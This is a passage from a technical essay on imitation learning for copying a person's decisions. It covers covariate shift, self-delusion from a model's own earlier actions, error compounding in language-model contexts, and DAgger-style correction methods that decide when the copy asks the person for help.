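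Spencer and colleagues attribute the problem to feedback. If a copy brakes once by mistake, its previous action at the next step is "brake", which predicts more braking, so the car stays where it is. They repeated earlier experiments in which cloning had done badly, including de Haan and colleagues', and got reasonable results with stronger optimisation and different networks.

In both accounts, the copy relies on an input that stops being a good guide once the copy is acting. The dispute matters because it affects what data a developer should collect. Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes of covariate shift. In the table, T and ε mean the same as in the quadratic bound, and C is the largest ratio, across all situations, of how often the copy is in a situation to how often the demonstrator is in it.

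| Regime | Policy class contains the demonstrator | Recordings cover the copy's situations | Extra loss from plain cloning | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Yes | Falls towards zero | More recordings |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, though some only rarely | Up to order TCε | A simulator |
| Hard | No | No | Up to order T²ε | A live demonstrator |

In the Goldilocks regime, a simulator shows how often the copy reaches each situation. If the demonstrator spends 1% of the time at the edge of the road and the copy spends 9% there, each recorded decision at the edge should count nine times in training. Spencer and colleagues prove that this reweighting reduces the loss to order Tε if these ratios are estimated accurately. They had little chance to test it, because plain cloning already came close to the demonstrator on most of the standard benchmarks. In the hard regime,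 the copy reaches situations where there are no recorded decisions to reweight, so somebody has to ask the demonstrator what to do there.

The policy class is unlikely to contain a policy that exactly matches a particular person, so copying an individual rarely falls in the easy regime. If the developer has no simulator, or the person never faced the situations the copy creates, the developer needs the person's live answers, which are no longer available after handover.

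Spencer and colleagues also concede, in line with the causal account, that cloning can fail even with unlimited data if something hidden influences the demonstrator's actions.

### Guesses that become evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses this case for sequence models, which predict the next item from everything before it. When a demonstrator knows something the copy doesn't, each of the demonstrator's actions is a clue to that knowledge, and a model trained on the recordings learns to use these clues. When the model then acts for itself, it treats its own guesses as clues too, an error Ortega and colleagues call *self-delusion*.

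One example has five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The demonstrator knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. An observer who sees the demonstrator play machine 3 should therefore multiply the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, by 0.6/0.1 = 6.

Now the copy plays without knowing which machine is best. It picks machine 3 at random and loses. Its own pick carries no information, so only the loss should count. The probability that machine 3 is the best should fall from 20% to

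(0.2 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.75) = 0.05 / 0.65 = 7.7%.

If the copy treats its pick as the demonstrator's, it gets

(0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.03 / 0.09 = 33%.

The copy lost on machine 3 but now rates it higher than before. Each further loss on machine 3 doubles its odds, because the pick multiplies them by 6 and the loss multiplies them by 1/3.

| Losing plays of machine 3 | Correct probability that it is the best | Probability if the copy counts its own picks |
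|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 33% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 89% |

Ortega and colleagues simulated each way of reasoning in three runs of 20 plays. Copies that treated their own picks as evidence settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs, and one of them played the same wrong machine 19 times and won only five of its 20 plays. Copies that learned only from the payouts settled on the best machine in all three runs.

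More recordings don't help, because the inference is correct for the recordings. *Shaking the foundations* proposes letting the copy act during training while the demonstrator, who knows the hidden fact, says what they would have done at each step. Ortega and colleagues left open how to train such a copy from recordings alone, and considered it impossible without assumptions about what is hidden.

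*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) predicts large delusions when most of the evidence about the hidden fact comes from the demonstrator's choices, and small ones when most of it comes from the consequences of actions. For example, if the best slot machine paid out 95% of the time and the others 5%, one loss would divide the odds that the machine just played is the best one by 19, which more than cancels the factor of 6.

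A demonstrator who already knows the answer never shows how to find it. In an example from *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024), one door hides a treasure and the other a tiger, and an agent can listen before opening either. The demonstrator knows where the treasure is, so it never listens. The copy therefore doesn't learn to listen and opens a door at random.

### Earlier mistakes in a language model's context

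A language model's context, the text it reads before each answer, usually includes its own earlier answers. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether mistakes in those answers cause further mistakes. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

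Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn. If accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, half the runs would still have been free of errors after about 69 turns. Even for Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, fewer than half the runs were still free of errors by turn 15.

Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial histories with a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100, to separate the effect of mistakes from that of a long context. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after an error-free history, but their accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose. They call this *self-conditioning* and suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation will continue an error-filled history with more errors.

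Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. For models without such reasoning, deleting older turns helped, though this works only when the task doesn't depend on them.

Later experiments confirm that past errors do harm, but suggest that extended reasoning fixes less of the problem than earlier work indicated. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) varied how many of a model's earlier statements were correct and found that this affected later statements, separately from the effect of length. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed 11 reasoning models a wrong solution to a problem and told them to check it before solving the problem themselves. On difficult questions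 from a 2024 mathematics competition, accuracy dropped from 52% to 18% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 65% to 41% for Qwen3-32B. GPT-5's accuracy hardly changed on those questions, but fell from 87.5% to 81.7% on the 2025 questions. Telling the models outright that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect.

This result probably differs from Sinha and colleagues' because the tasks differ. A model can add the next number without looking at how it added the earlier ones, but it can't easily ignore a worked solution to the problem it is solving. Cheng and colleagues' setting is closer to that of a copy answering email, which has to read the first nine messages in a thread to answer the tenth.

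A single wrong value can also persist without any rise in the rate of new mistakes. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B number a series of records and secretly added 10 to one of its answers. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When an exact external count preceded every message, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps. A model can also stay accurate over a long run. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) reports one that carried an exact calculation through 196 dependent tool calls, with repeated attempts at the elementary operations to make them reliable.

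### Repairing the record and repairing the world

Deleting the mistakes from the history can stop a bad habit in small models. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that agents tended to repeat a command they had just seen fail, and that replacing the command's text with a description of the failure ended the exact repeats.

But the copy's actions also have effects outside its history, and editing the history doesn't undo them. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents at 319 points where they had stored a wrong value, and let GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over. With a truthful note giving the mistake and the correct value, 66% of the next few entries ended up correct, compared with 51% with an empty note. In another condition, rewriting the history to show the agent storing the correct value, while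 leaving the wrong one in place, lowered the share from 50% to 44%. By the same logic, if the copy emails a client something wrong, the client may still act on it after the email is deleted from the copy's history.

How well an agent recovers from a mistake depends heavily on the feedback it gets. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,518 agent runs, most of them with every step labeled correct or incorrect. Software engineering agents got 3.0% of steps wrong after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. For agents operating a computer terminal, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Hard tasks could account for part of this gap, since they produce clusters of mistakes even when one mistake doesn't cause the next. After a first mistake, software agents still solved the task 72% of the time and terminal agents only 19%.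 Rahman and colleagues attribute this difference to the failing tests and error messages that alert software agents to mistakes they overlooked.

### Private reasons

A copy can answer differently from the person it imitates without failing any test. Suppose an analyst turned down certain suppliers after confidential phone calls. The analyst's files record the refusals but not the calls, and they show that a supplier refused once was usually refused again. After handover, the copy refuses a sound supplier by mistake. When the supplier writes again, the thread contains a refusal, which in the analyst's files was good evidence of a reason not to buy. The copy refuses again, although there was never a reason. The supplier goes elsewhere, so no later result shows that the refusals were wrong, and a colleague who reads the thread sees a firm and consistent analyst. The copy's consistency with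 its own past messages is therefore weak evidence that it agrees with the person.

Before handover, the analyst could write a short reason next to each decision, which would make part of the hidden cause observable to the copy. Labelling the copy's messages as its own takes less work but may achieve little by itself. Ortega and colleagues advise treating the demonstrator's action and the same action by the copy as different symbols, whose consequences the copy must learn separately. The analyst's files contain no messages from the copy, so the copy can't learn from them what the analyst would have done after reading one.

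## Corrections from the demonstrator on the copy's own mistakes

While the analyst is still available, a developer can let the copy act and ask the analyst what they would have done in each situation it reaches. The standard procedure for this is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross and colleagues published in 2011.

### The DAgger algorithm

DAgger works in rounds. In round i, the developer takes these steps:

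1. Let a mixture of the two policies act. At each decision the demonstrator chooses with probability β_i, and otherwise the current copy chooses.
2. Ask the demonstrator which action they would take in every situation visited, including those in which the copy chose.
3. Add these labelled situations to the data from all earlier rounds.
4. Train a new copy on the combined data.
5. Lower β and start the next round.

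The first round normally has β = 1, which makes it ordinary behavioural cloning. In later rounds the copy's actions, including its mistakes, help decide which situations the run reaches. Only the demonstrator's actions in those situations enter the training data, so the copy is not trained to imitate its own mistakes.

In the earlier driving example, the copy made about one in eleven of its decisions at the edge of the road and failed to steer back in 90% of them. If it drives for 1,000 decisions in the second round, the demonstrator labels about 91 situations at the edge, all with "steer back". If retraining then cuts the failure rate there to 10%, the copy makes only 1.1% of its decisions at the edge. Its error rate on the situations it encounters falls from 9.1% to 1.1%, even though its error rate in the middle of the road is unchanged.

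Mixing in the demonstrator's actions is useful early on, when a poor copy would waste labels on situations that a better copy never reaches. But even a little mixing keeps the data from being fully on-policy. If the demonstrator makes each decision with probability β, the copy controls a whole run of T decisions with probability (1 − β)^T. For T = 100, that is 0.003% at β = 0.1, 37% at β = 0.01 and 90% at β = 0.001. If β starts at 1 and halves every round, it drops below 0.01 in the eighth round. Ross and colleagues require only that the average of β over all rounds tends to zero. In their experiments, the simplest schedule, in which the demonstrator acts in the first round and only labels after that, often worked best.

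### The no-regret argument

Each new copy leads to new situations, so the rounds might never settle down. Ross and colleagues address this with a result from *online learning*, where a learner commits to a policy in each round, then sees the loss and may revise the policy. Here a policy's loss in a round is its error rate in the situations that arose in that round. The learner's *regret* is its average loss over all rounds minus the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight. A *no-regret* method is one whose regret tends to zero as the rounds continue.

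Retraining on all the data so far is a no-regret method if the loss is strongly convex, meaning roughly that it is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. (Neural networks generally don't satisfy this condition, so for them the theorem is a guide and not a guarantee.) Leaving aside the mixing, the rest of the argument is short:

1. The learner's loss in round i is the current copy's error rate on its own situations.
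2. Over N rounds, the average of these error rates is at most ε_N + γ_N. Here ε_N is the error rate of the best single policy on all the collected situations, and γ_N is the regret.
3. The best copy is at least as good as the average one. At least one copy therefore has an error rate of at most ε_N + γ_N on the situations it brings about itself.

That copy may not be the last one, so the developer has to compare the copies, which may take more labels. If each round has unlimited runs, γ_N falls to order 1/T after a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, which means a constant number of extra mistakes per run. With only a few runs per round, the basic proof requires on the order of T² rounds. For T = 100 and one run per round, that is about 10,000 runs and a million labels, before any constant factors.

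More rounds don't necessarily reduce ε_N, because the policy class may not contain the analyst's policy.

### Recoverability

A low error rate on the copy's own situations limits how often it goes wrong, but the total cost also depends on what each mistake does. To connect the two, Ross and colleagues imagine a run in which the demonstrator makes every decision, then give the copy the first decision, then the first two, and so on until it makes all T. Each step in this sequence changes the expected cost only if the copy would choose differently at the decision it has just gained. The increase is then at most u, the extra cost of one wrong action when the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. If the copy's error rate on its own situations is ε, adding up the T steps gives

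extra cost ≤ u × T × ε.

A small u means high recoverability. If the road has a grass verge and the demonstrator can steer back at once, u is about 1, and with ε = 1% and T = 100 the copy loses at most about one step. If there is a ditch, u can be as large as 100, which raises the bound to 100 steps, the entire run. When u grows in proportion to T, the bound grows with T², as it does for plain cloning. Corrections teach the copy how to recover from mistakes, so they don't help with mistakes that the demonstrator couldn't recover from either, such as sending confidential figures to the wrong client when the copy is doing an analyst's job.

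A developer copying an individual may care only about the number of disagreements between the copy and the demonstrator. Then u is never more than 1, because a demonstrator who takes over agrees with their own choices. Disagreements therefore grow at most linearly with T in every task, including the one with the ditch, but the count doesn't measure how much harm each one does.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a person steered a kart around a track floating in space, and a simple controller learned from coarse images of the screen. Training on more of the person's laps did not help the cloned controller, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds of one lap each, and never after 15. In Super Mario Bros., where a planning program was the demonstrator,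 the cloned Mario often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so its recordings didn't show how to get away from one. DAgger's early copies got stuck too, but the planner labeled those situations with the action it would take, and later copies learned to get free.

### What the guarantee covers after corrections end

The copy's policy stops changing once the demonstrator stops labelling. If its surroundings also stay the same, it keeps meeting the same mix of situations as when the demonstrator was correcting it, so its error rate should not change, though this is not assured with plain cloning.

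The guarantee doesn't cover changes in the world after handover. Suppose an analyst's copy has an error rate of 1.1% at handover, and a new regulation then leads to a type of request that never came up before, which accounts for 5% of the copy's decisions. If the copy gets all of these wrong, its error rate rises to about 6%. If a share x of its decisions moves to new situations, its error rate can rise by up to x. That share can grow beyond the new requests, because a wrong answer to one of them may lead to further unfamiliar situations. Longer runs cause the same problem even if the world doesn't change. If the analyst only ever corrected the first ten messages in a thread, the guarantee doesn't cover the fiftieth.

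### Gathering recoveries without a live loop

*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) lists three drawbacks of DAgger: corrections are tedious to provide, a half-trained copy can take a physical robot into dangerous states, and repeated retraining uses a lot of computation. People can also find it hard to control a machine when control keeps switching between them and the copy.

Noise injection avoids this because the demonstrator stays in control throughout. DART adds a method for making the noise resemble the copy's own errors. The developer trains a first copy on a few demonstrations and measures how its actions differ from the demonstrator's. The developer then scales these differences, using a guess at how large the finished copy's errors will be, to set the direction and size of the noise for the next demonstrations. For example, with discrete actions and without this scaling, if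 the copy disagrees with 4% of the demonstrator's decisions, the equipment replaces 4% of the demonstrator's actions with random alternatives.

The theoretical support for DART is modest. Laskey and colleagues prove that the copy's total error on its own runs differs from its total error on the noisy demonstrations by at most T × √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence between the two distributions of runs. Gaussian noise keeps this divergence finite, whereas without noise it is infinite as soon as the copy does something a consistent demonstrator never would. But the two errors can't differ by more than T anyway, so the bound is only informative if the divergence is below 2, which the proof doesn't establish. The proof also assumes that the noise doesn't change how the demonstrator behaves.

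Their experiment with people is more persuasive. Four people with robotics experience taught a robot to reach a mustard bottle behind other groceries in a cupboard. After 40 demonstrations per method, copies trained on ordinary recordings succeeded in 49% of trials, compared with 79% for copies trained with DART. A noisier setting of DART gave 72%, perhaps because the noise made the robot too hard to control. In a simulated walking task with a humanoid, the noise reduced the demonstrator's reward by only 5%, whereas the policies that DAgger ran during training earned over 80% less than the demonstrator. Laskey and colleagues expect no benefit from noise when the copy can match the demonstrator perfectly and has enough data.

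In *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (Wang and Kantor, 2026), the demonstrator takes over when the copy is in trouble and gives corrections without any added noise. Software then compares the copy's predicted actions with the recorded ones to estimate the direction of the copy's errors. To estimate their size, it simulates blends of recorded and predicted actions and extrapolates to the copy in full control. Finally, it uses these estimates to generate starting points displaced from each recorded correction, and calculates a smooth path from each point back to the recording.

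In a simulated task where a flat robot arm reaches around obstacles, cloning succeeded in 68.0% of trials. Five rounds of corrections raised this to 87.3% without the added noise and 89.3% with it. Over all rounds, the noise added an average of 2.8 points, and it worked as well as the best fixed noise level that Wang and Kantor could pick in hindsight. In a more realistic simulation of reaching for an engine lever, the method's lead shrank from 68.8% versus 57.4% after one round to 63.4% versus 58.1% after two, with standard errors of 4 to 6 points.

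The demonstrator in both tasks was a path-planning program. The method also requires calculating the way back, as Pomerleau's shifted camera images did. To collect recoveries from an analyst, a developer would need the analyst to respond to some bad messages, whether the copy wrote them or the developer planted them.

### Language models that correct other language models

In most recent work on corrections, a stronger "teacher" language model takes the demonstrator's place, and a smaller "student" language model is the copy.

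In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes its own text, and the teacher supplies the probability it would have given to each token (a word or part of a word). Training moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's on that text. This gives very detailed feedback, but it requires probabilities that aren't available from many commercial models and that no person could write down.

In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) returned to using labels. At each turn of a programming task, either the teacher or the student was randomly chosen to act, and the teacher's share of turns fell over the course of training. The teacher labeled every turn with the action it would have taken, whoever acted. The researchers tested students with 4 and 8 billion parameters on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The table shows the share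 of problems solved.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None of the methods below | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Imitation of the teacher's own runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger, with random turns | 27.3% | 29.8% |

These scores measure the student's skill. To measure its fidelity to the teacher, Li and colleagues let the 4B student act in 100 tasks and computed the KL divergence between its token probabilities and the teacher's in the contexts it reached. Under plain imitation, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 early in training, then rose to 0.126. Further training on the teacher's runs therefore made the student less like the teacher in the student's own runs. With DAgger, the divergence stayed near 0.10.

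They used KL divergence in the reverse order, weighted by the student's probabilities, which makes it less sensitive to behaviour the student has dropped. For the manager who refuses one request in ten and the copy that never refuses, the reverse divergence is only 0.105, while the forward divergence is infinite. The measured divergence could therefore be low even if the student had lost one of the demonstrator's habits.

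In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) have the student start a programming task and the teacher take over at a random turn and finish it. They keep the runs that pass the software's tests and train the student only on the teacher's part. Compared with imitating complete teacher runs, this gave relative improvements on SWE-bench Verified of 14% for a 7B student and 13% for a 32B student. Training on the student's turns as well removed nearly all of the 32B student's gain, even though those runs had passed the tests.

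Lauffer's *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* gives two reasons for not labeling turn by turn. Running the software's tests can't check a single corrective action, and a teacher that steps in at every turn has to process the history afresh each time. The drawback is that DAgger's no-regret guarantee isn't known to apply, since everything after the teacher takes over depends on the teacher's actions.

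Lauffer and colleagues also measured how far students trained on a teacher's runs moved away from the teacher during a task. They converted the history at each turn into a numerical vector and compared the distributions of student and teacher vectors. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then rose more slowly. Random subsets of the teacher's own runs stayed close to each other, so the growth wasn't just the normal spread of long runs.

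The teacher may not need to finish the task. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) compares corrections of different lengths. In a question-answering task, two turns scored within 0.1 points of letting the teacher finish and cost 14% less. In command-line tasks, three turns scored 7.8 points higher than one turn and cost 11% more. In a text-based household simulation, five turns scored 1.8 points below full corrections, a difference within the margin of error. One turn may be too short to show a recovery, while a long correction mostly covers situations the teacher created. The teacher also has to read the whole history before its first turn, so the next few turns add comparatively little cost. They would probably also take little extra effort for an analyst who has just read a long thread.

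None of these teachers was a person, and fatigue doesn't limit how many labels a model can give. In the kart game, 20 rounds produced about 20,000 labels, which took the person a little over an hour at five steering decisions per second. An analyst who needs two minutes to read a thread and decide would need about 667 hours, or 17 working weeks, to produce as many. Lauffer and colleagues mention human experts only as a possible extension. Rules for when the copy should ask for a label can reduce the analyst's work, but even a willing analyst makes mistakes.

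### A demonstrator who makes random slips

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* analyses a demonstrator who makes a random slip with probability η at each decision and otherwise acts as intended. The copy has to learn the intended behaviour. Let Δ be the acceptable squared Hellinger distance between the copy's runs and those of a demonstrator who never slips. When the intended choices are deterministic, the number of recordings needed in the worst case is of order

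(1 − η)^−(T+2) × log|Π| / Δ,

which grows exponentially with the horizon T. If the copy acts and the same unreliable demonstrator labels its situations, it is enough to have a number of runs of order

T² × log|Π| / (Δ² × (1 − η)²).

The difference arises because a slip by the demonstrator in a recording changes everything that happens afterwards. In the worst case, only slip-free runs show the intended behaviour late in the task. With a slip rate of 5%, one run in 169 is free of slips after 100 decisions, and one in 28,500 after 200. When the copy is acting, a slip by the demonstrator only produces one wrong label. The run continues from the copy's own action, and correct labels from other runs can outweigh the wrong one. With the copy acting, doubling T quadruples the required number of runs.

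This result fits Foster and colleagues' finding that recordings are enough for a consistent demonstrator within the policy class, whatever the horizon. Without slips, η is zero and the exponential factor is 1. The factor also stays small if slips are rare relative to the length of the run. At a slip rate of 0.1%, it is about 1.1 for 100 decisions.

Both bounds assume that the learner is given how often slips occur and what they look like. Without this information, *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* still proves a guarantee for on-policy labels if the intended choice is deterministic and remains more common than any single type of slip. Scattered typing errors meet this condition, but a habitual error doesn't because it looks like the intended choice in the labels.

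In one experiment, a small language model was trained to add 31 numbers modulo 7 by a teacher that had a 20% chance of going wrong at each token and wrote only random tokens after its first error. The model learned nothing from imitating recordings or from standard on-policy distillation, even after more than a million interactions with the teacher. It reached perfect accuracy with a version of distillation in which it always acted on its most probable choice. When the teacher made no errors, the model learned fastest by plain imitation. The noisy teacher matches the theory's bad case very closely, since everything it writes after its first error is useless. A person who makes a mistake usually notices and carries on sensibly, so recordings of real people should lose less of their value.

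For a copy of an individual, the developer also has to decide what counts as a slip. If the copy should reproduce the analyst as they are, bad days included, it should reproduce their inconsistent choices too. Cloning can then fit the distribution of the analyst's runs from recordings, with no exponential penalty, provided the policy class contains the analyst's policy. If the copy should instead choose what the analyst would choose with full attention, recordings of long runs can be very poor evidence, and the developer needs the analyst's answers on the copy's own runs before handover.

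## When the copy should ask the person, and how asking tapers off

Handover can be gradual. An analyst could check every message in the first week, one in ten after a month and one a day after a year. Either the analyst or the copy then has to choose which decisions the analyst sees.

### When the person decides

In *HG-DAgger* (2018), Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues let the person decide when to intervene. The copy drives while the demonstrator watches. When the car gets into trouble, the demonstrator takes the wheel, steers back to safety and returns control. Only the demonstrator's driving during these takeovers enters the training data. In ordinary DAgger, the demonstrator's steering often has no effect on the car, and Kelly and colleagues argue that people steer badly when the car doesn't respond to them.

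Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. The plain clone left the road six times and DAgger's copy left it once, and each hit one obstacle. HG-DAgger's copy stayed on the road and hit no obstacles, but Kelly and colleagues caution that the test was too short to be statistically convincing.

The takeovers can also be used to set a threshold for the copy's uncertainty. The copy was an *ensemble*, several networks trained for the same task, and the spread of their outputs measured its uncertainty. Kelly and colleagues recorded this uncertainty at each takeover and set the threshold at the average of the last quarter of these values. In simulation, the finished copy had 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started above the threshold as when it started below it.

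With HG-DAgger, the person gives fewer labels but still has to watch the whole time. People also react late. A driver who grabs the wheel just before hitting a tree teaches the copy to avoid trees, but not to stay on the road. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) measured the effect of late takeovers on a simulated humanoid, using a program as the demonstrator to control the delay. With equal amounts of data, HG-DAgger's copies earned a reward of 4,165 after prompt takeovers, 3,714 after average ones and 3,343 after late ones.

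In Zhu and colleagues' driving tests, people sometimes reacted late without being told to, either because they missed a mistake or because they waited to see whether the car would recover. Zhu and colleagues expect people to react later as the copy improves, because people will trust it more. If so, the corrections would get worse as handover approaches.

Their remedy is to ask the person afterwards how late each takeover was, on a four-point scale from "minor mistake" to "already crashed". A program then learns a penalty for each action by comparing stretches of driving. A stretch that led to a takeover must deserve a higher penalty than one that didn't, provided the person was at least as tolerant during the stretch that led to the takeover. The copy learns to imitate the person and to avoid actions with high penalties. With over 2,200 takeovers on a simulated highway, this cut the share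 of runs that ended in a crash or off the road from 85% to 34%. At an intersection, the share fell only from 45% to 40%. An analyst could give similar information by noting that a thread went wrong three messages before they stepped in.

### When the copy decides

If the person isn't watching, the copy needs a signal it can compute alone to decide when to ask. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduced SafeDAgger, in which a second network predicts whether the copy's steering differs from the demonstrator's by more than a fixed limit. The limit was 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the gap exceeded it in about a fifth of the initial training examples. Whenever the network predicts a larger gap, the demonstrator drives. In a racing simulator, a plain clone with this safeguard completed every test lap, with the demonstrator in control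 7.1% of the time on empty roads and 10.8% in traffic. These shares fell in later training rounds. The demonstrator was a rule-based program, so the figures don't measure how much effort a person would save.

*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) lets the copy act only if its ensemble's spread and the gap between its action and the demonstrator's are both below thresholds set by hand. In a pendulum task, a rule based on the gap alone let the copy act in scattered, unfamiliar situations where it happened to agree with the demonstrator. The limit on spread confined it to situations close to the training data. But measuring the gap requires the demonstrator's answer, and Menda and colleagues weren't trying to reduce questions within a run. They also concede that a familiar situation can be dangerous, for instance if the demonstrator often has to pass close to a hazard.

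Counting questions alone misses part of the person's effort, because each interruption also costs time. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, define the burden as

L × (switches of control) + (actions by the person),

where L is the time one switch takes, measured in actions. Ten takeovers of two actions each cost 20L + 20, while two takeovers of ten actions each cost only 4L + 20. SafeDAgger uses the same threshold for asking and for handing back, so control can flicker between the two. LazyDAgger hands back only when the gap falls below a second, lower threshold, much as a thermostat switches on at 18 degrees and off at 21. During a takeover it can measure the gap directly from the person's actions.

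In three simulated control tasks, LazyDAgger needed 60% fewer switches than SafeDAgger and 88% fewer demonstrator actions than DAgger. When a real robot smoothed and folded a cloth with a person's help, LazyDAgger succeeded in eight of ten trials and SafeDAgger in two. LazyDAgger used 21 switches and 43 human actions, while SafeDAgger used 53 and 34. By the formula, LazyDAgger's burden is lower whenever a switch takes longer than 0.28 actions, as it almost certainly would for an analyst who has to stop other work and read a thread.

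*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) lets the person set a budget, such as asking at 1% of decisions. The copy asks if a situation is novel (the ensemble's spread is high) or risky (a learned estimate of the chance of finishing the task is low). The method sets each threshold so that 1% of the situations the copy has already visited exceed it. In a simulated task of placing a ring over a peg, novelty triggered switches at 1.15% of decisions and risk at 0.79%, so two thresholds with a 1% budget each can add up to nearly 2%.

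The table compares four rules on this task. The first two columns of figures are averages per successful training run, and the last two are success rates after training.

| Rule | Who starts a takeover | Takeovers | Human actions | Success alone | Success with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | Copy | 3.9 | 19.8 | 24% | 85% |
| LazyDAgger | Copy | 1.5 | 13.2 | 48% | 55% |
| HG-DAgger | Person | 1.5 | 20.3 | 57% | 100% |
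| ThriftyDAgger | Copy | 0.9 | 43.6 | 73% | 100% |

ThriftyDAgger interrupted the person least often but kept them longest. Its advantage was clearer when ten people each supervised three simulated robots at once. They completed an average of 9.2 tasks with ThriftyDAgger, 5.1 with LazyDAgger or HG-DAgger, and 3.0 with SafeDAgger. Between interruptions they played a card-matching game, finding 33 pairs with ThriftyDAgger and 21 with LazyDAgger. With HG-DAgger they had no time for the game because they had to watch all three robots.

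Hoque and colleagues suggest a smaller budget for asking the person after training than during it, which is one way to taper off. But the risk signal requires a definition of success, so a copy of an individual may have to decide when to ask based on novelty alone. Novelty would miss cases where the person has changed their mind about a familiar situation.

### Conformal prediction and a demonstrator who changes

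*Conformal prediction* uses a record of past errors to build a range that contains the right answer with a chosen probability. Suppose a copy predicts the demonstrator's steering angle, and the developer has the sizes of its errors in 99 earlier cases. If the next case comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked by size. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the earlier errors. If that earlier error is 2 degrees, a range of 2 degrees either side of the prediction has a 90% chance of containing the demonstrator's angle. The method works for any copy, though a poor copy gets a wide range.

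The argument fails if the demonstrator changes, because old errors then predict new ones poorly. An online version adjusts the range after every answer. If the target is for 90% of answers to fall inside the range, each answer outside it widens the range by 0.9 × γ on each side, and each answer inside it narrows the range by 0.1 × γ on each side, where γ is a chosen step size. These adjustments cancel out when one answer in ten falls outside the range.

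But people don't answer at every step. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) divides each adjustment by the probability p of getting an answer at that step, and leaves the range unchanged when there is no answer. With γ = 0.1 degrees and p = 20%, a miss widens the range by 0.45 degrees and a hit narrows it by 0.05. Each answer counts for five decisions, so the average adjustment per decision is the same as with constant feedback.

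With their method, ConformalDAgger, the copy asks for help when the range becomes wider than a fixed limit, so it asks more often only when recent answers have widened the range. Zhao and colleagues tested it on a simulated robot that carries a cup to the place its demonstrator prefers. The simulated demonstrator also stepped in unasked 20% of the time. When the preferred place changed, the demonstrator's share of control rose from about 20% to 60% in the same round. With EnsembleDAgger it stayed near 30%, probably because networks trained on the same old data can all agree on the old place. ConformalDAgger's copy also learned the new place faster. When the place moved in three smaller steps, ConformalDAgger's copy asked clearly more often than EnsembleDAgger's only at the second step.

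An experiment with a real robot arm gave a similar result when its operator switched from wiping a whiteboard in straight lines to wiping in zigzags. ConformalDAgger asked for much more help after the switch and learned a clearer zigzag than SafeDAgger or EnsembleDAgger.

The 90% guarantee applies to the long-run average, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real robots run for a limited time. They also assume that the person answers every question. A copy can detect a change in the person only through their answers, including some it didn't ask for. If the answers stop, the range stays at its last width, so a narrow range after a year of silence is no evidence that the person still agrees.

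### Asking with the leftover probability

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) make asking part of the copy's policy. Most theory on imitation assumes that the copy can start each run afresh, but they allow a world that never resets, just as a sales representative can't restart a relationship with a client. The world and the demonstrator may both behave randomly, and their behavior may depend on everything that has happened so far.

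The copy starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight. At every decision it takes four steps:

1. **Update the weights.** Multiply each model's prior weight by the probabilities it gave to the demonstrator's actual choices, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. This is the *posterior*. Only decisions made by the demonstrator count, so the copy avoids the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe.
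2. **Select the top models.** Rank the models by weight. Keep a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it, where α is a small number that the developer chooses.
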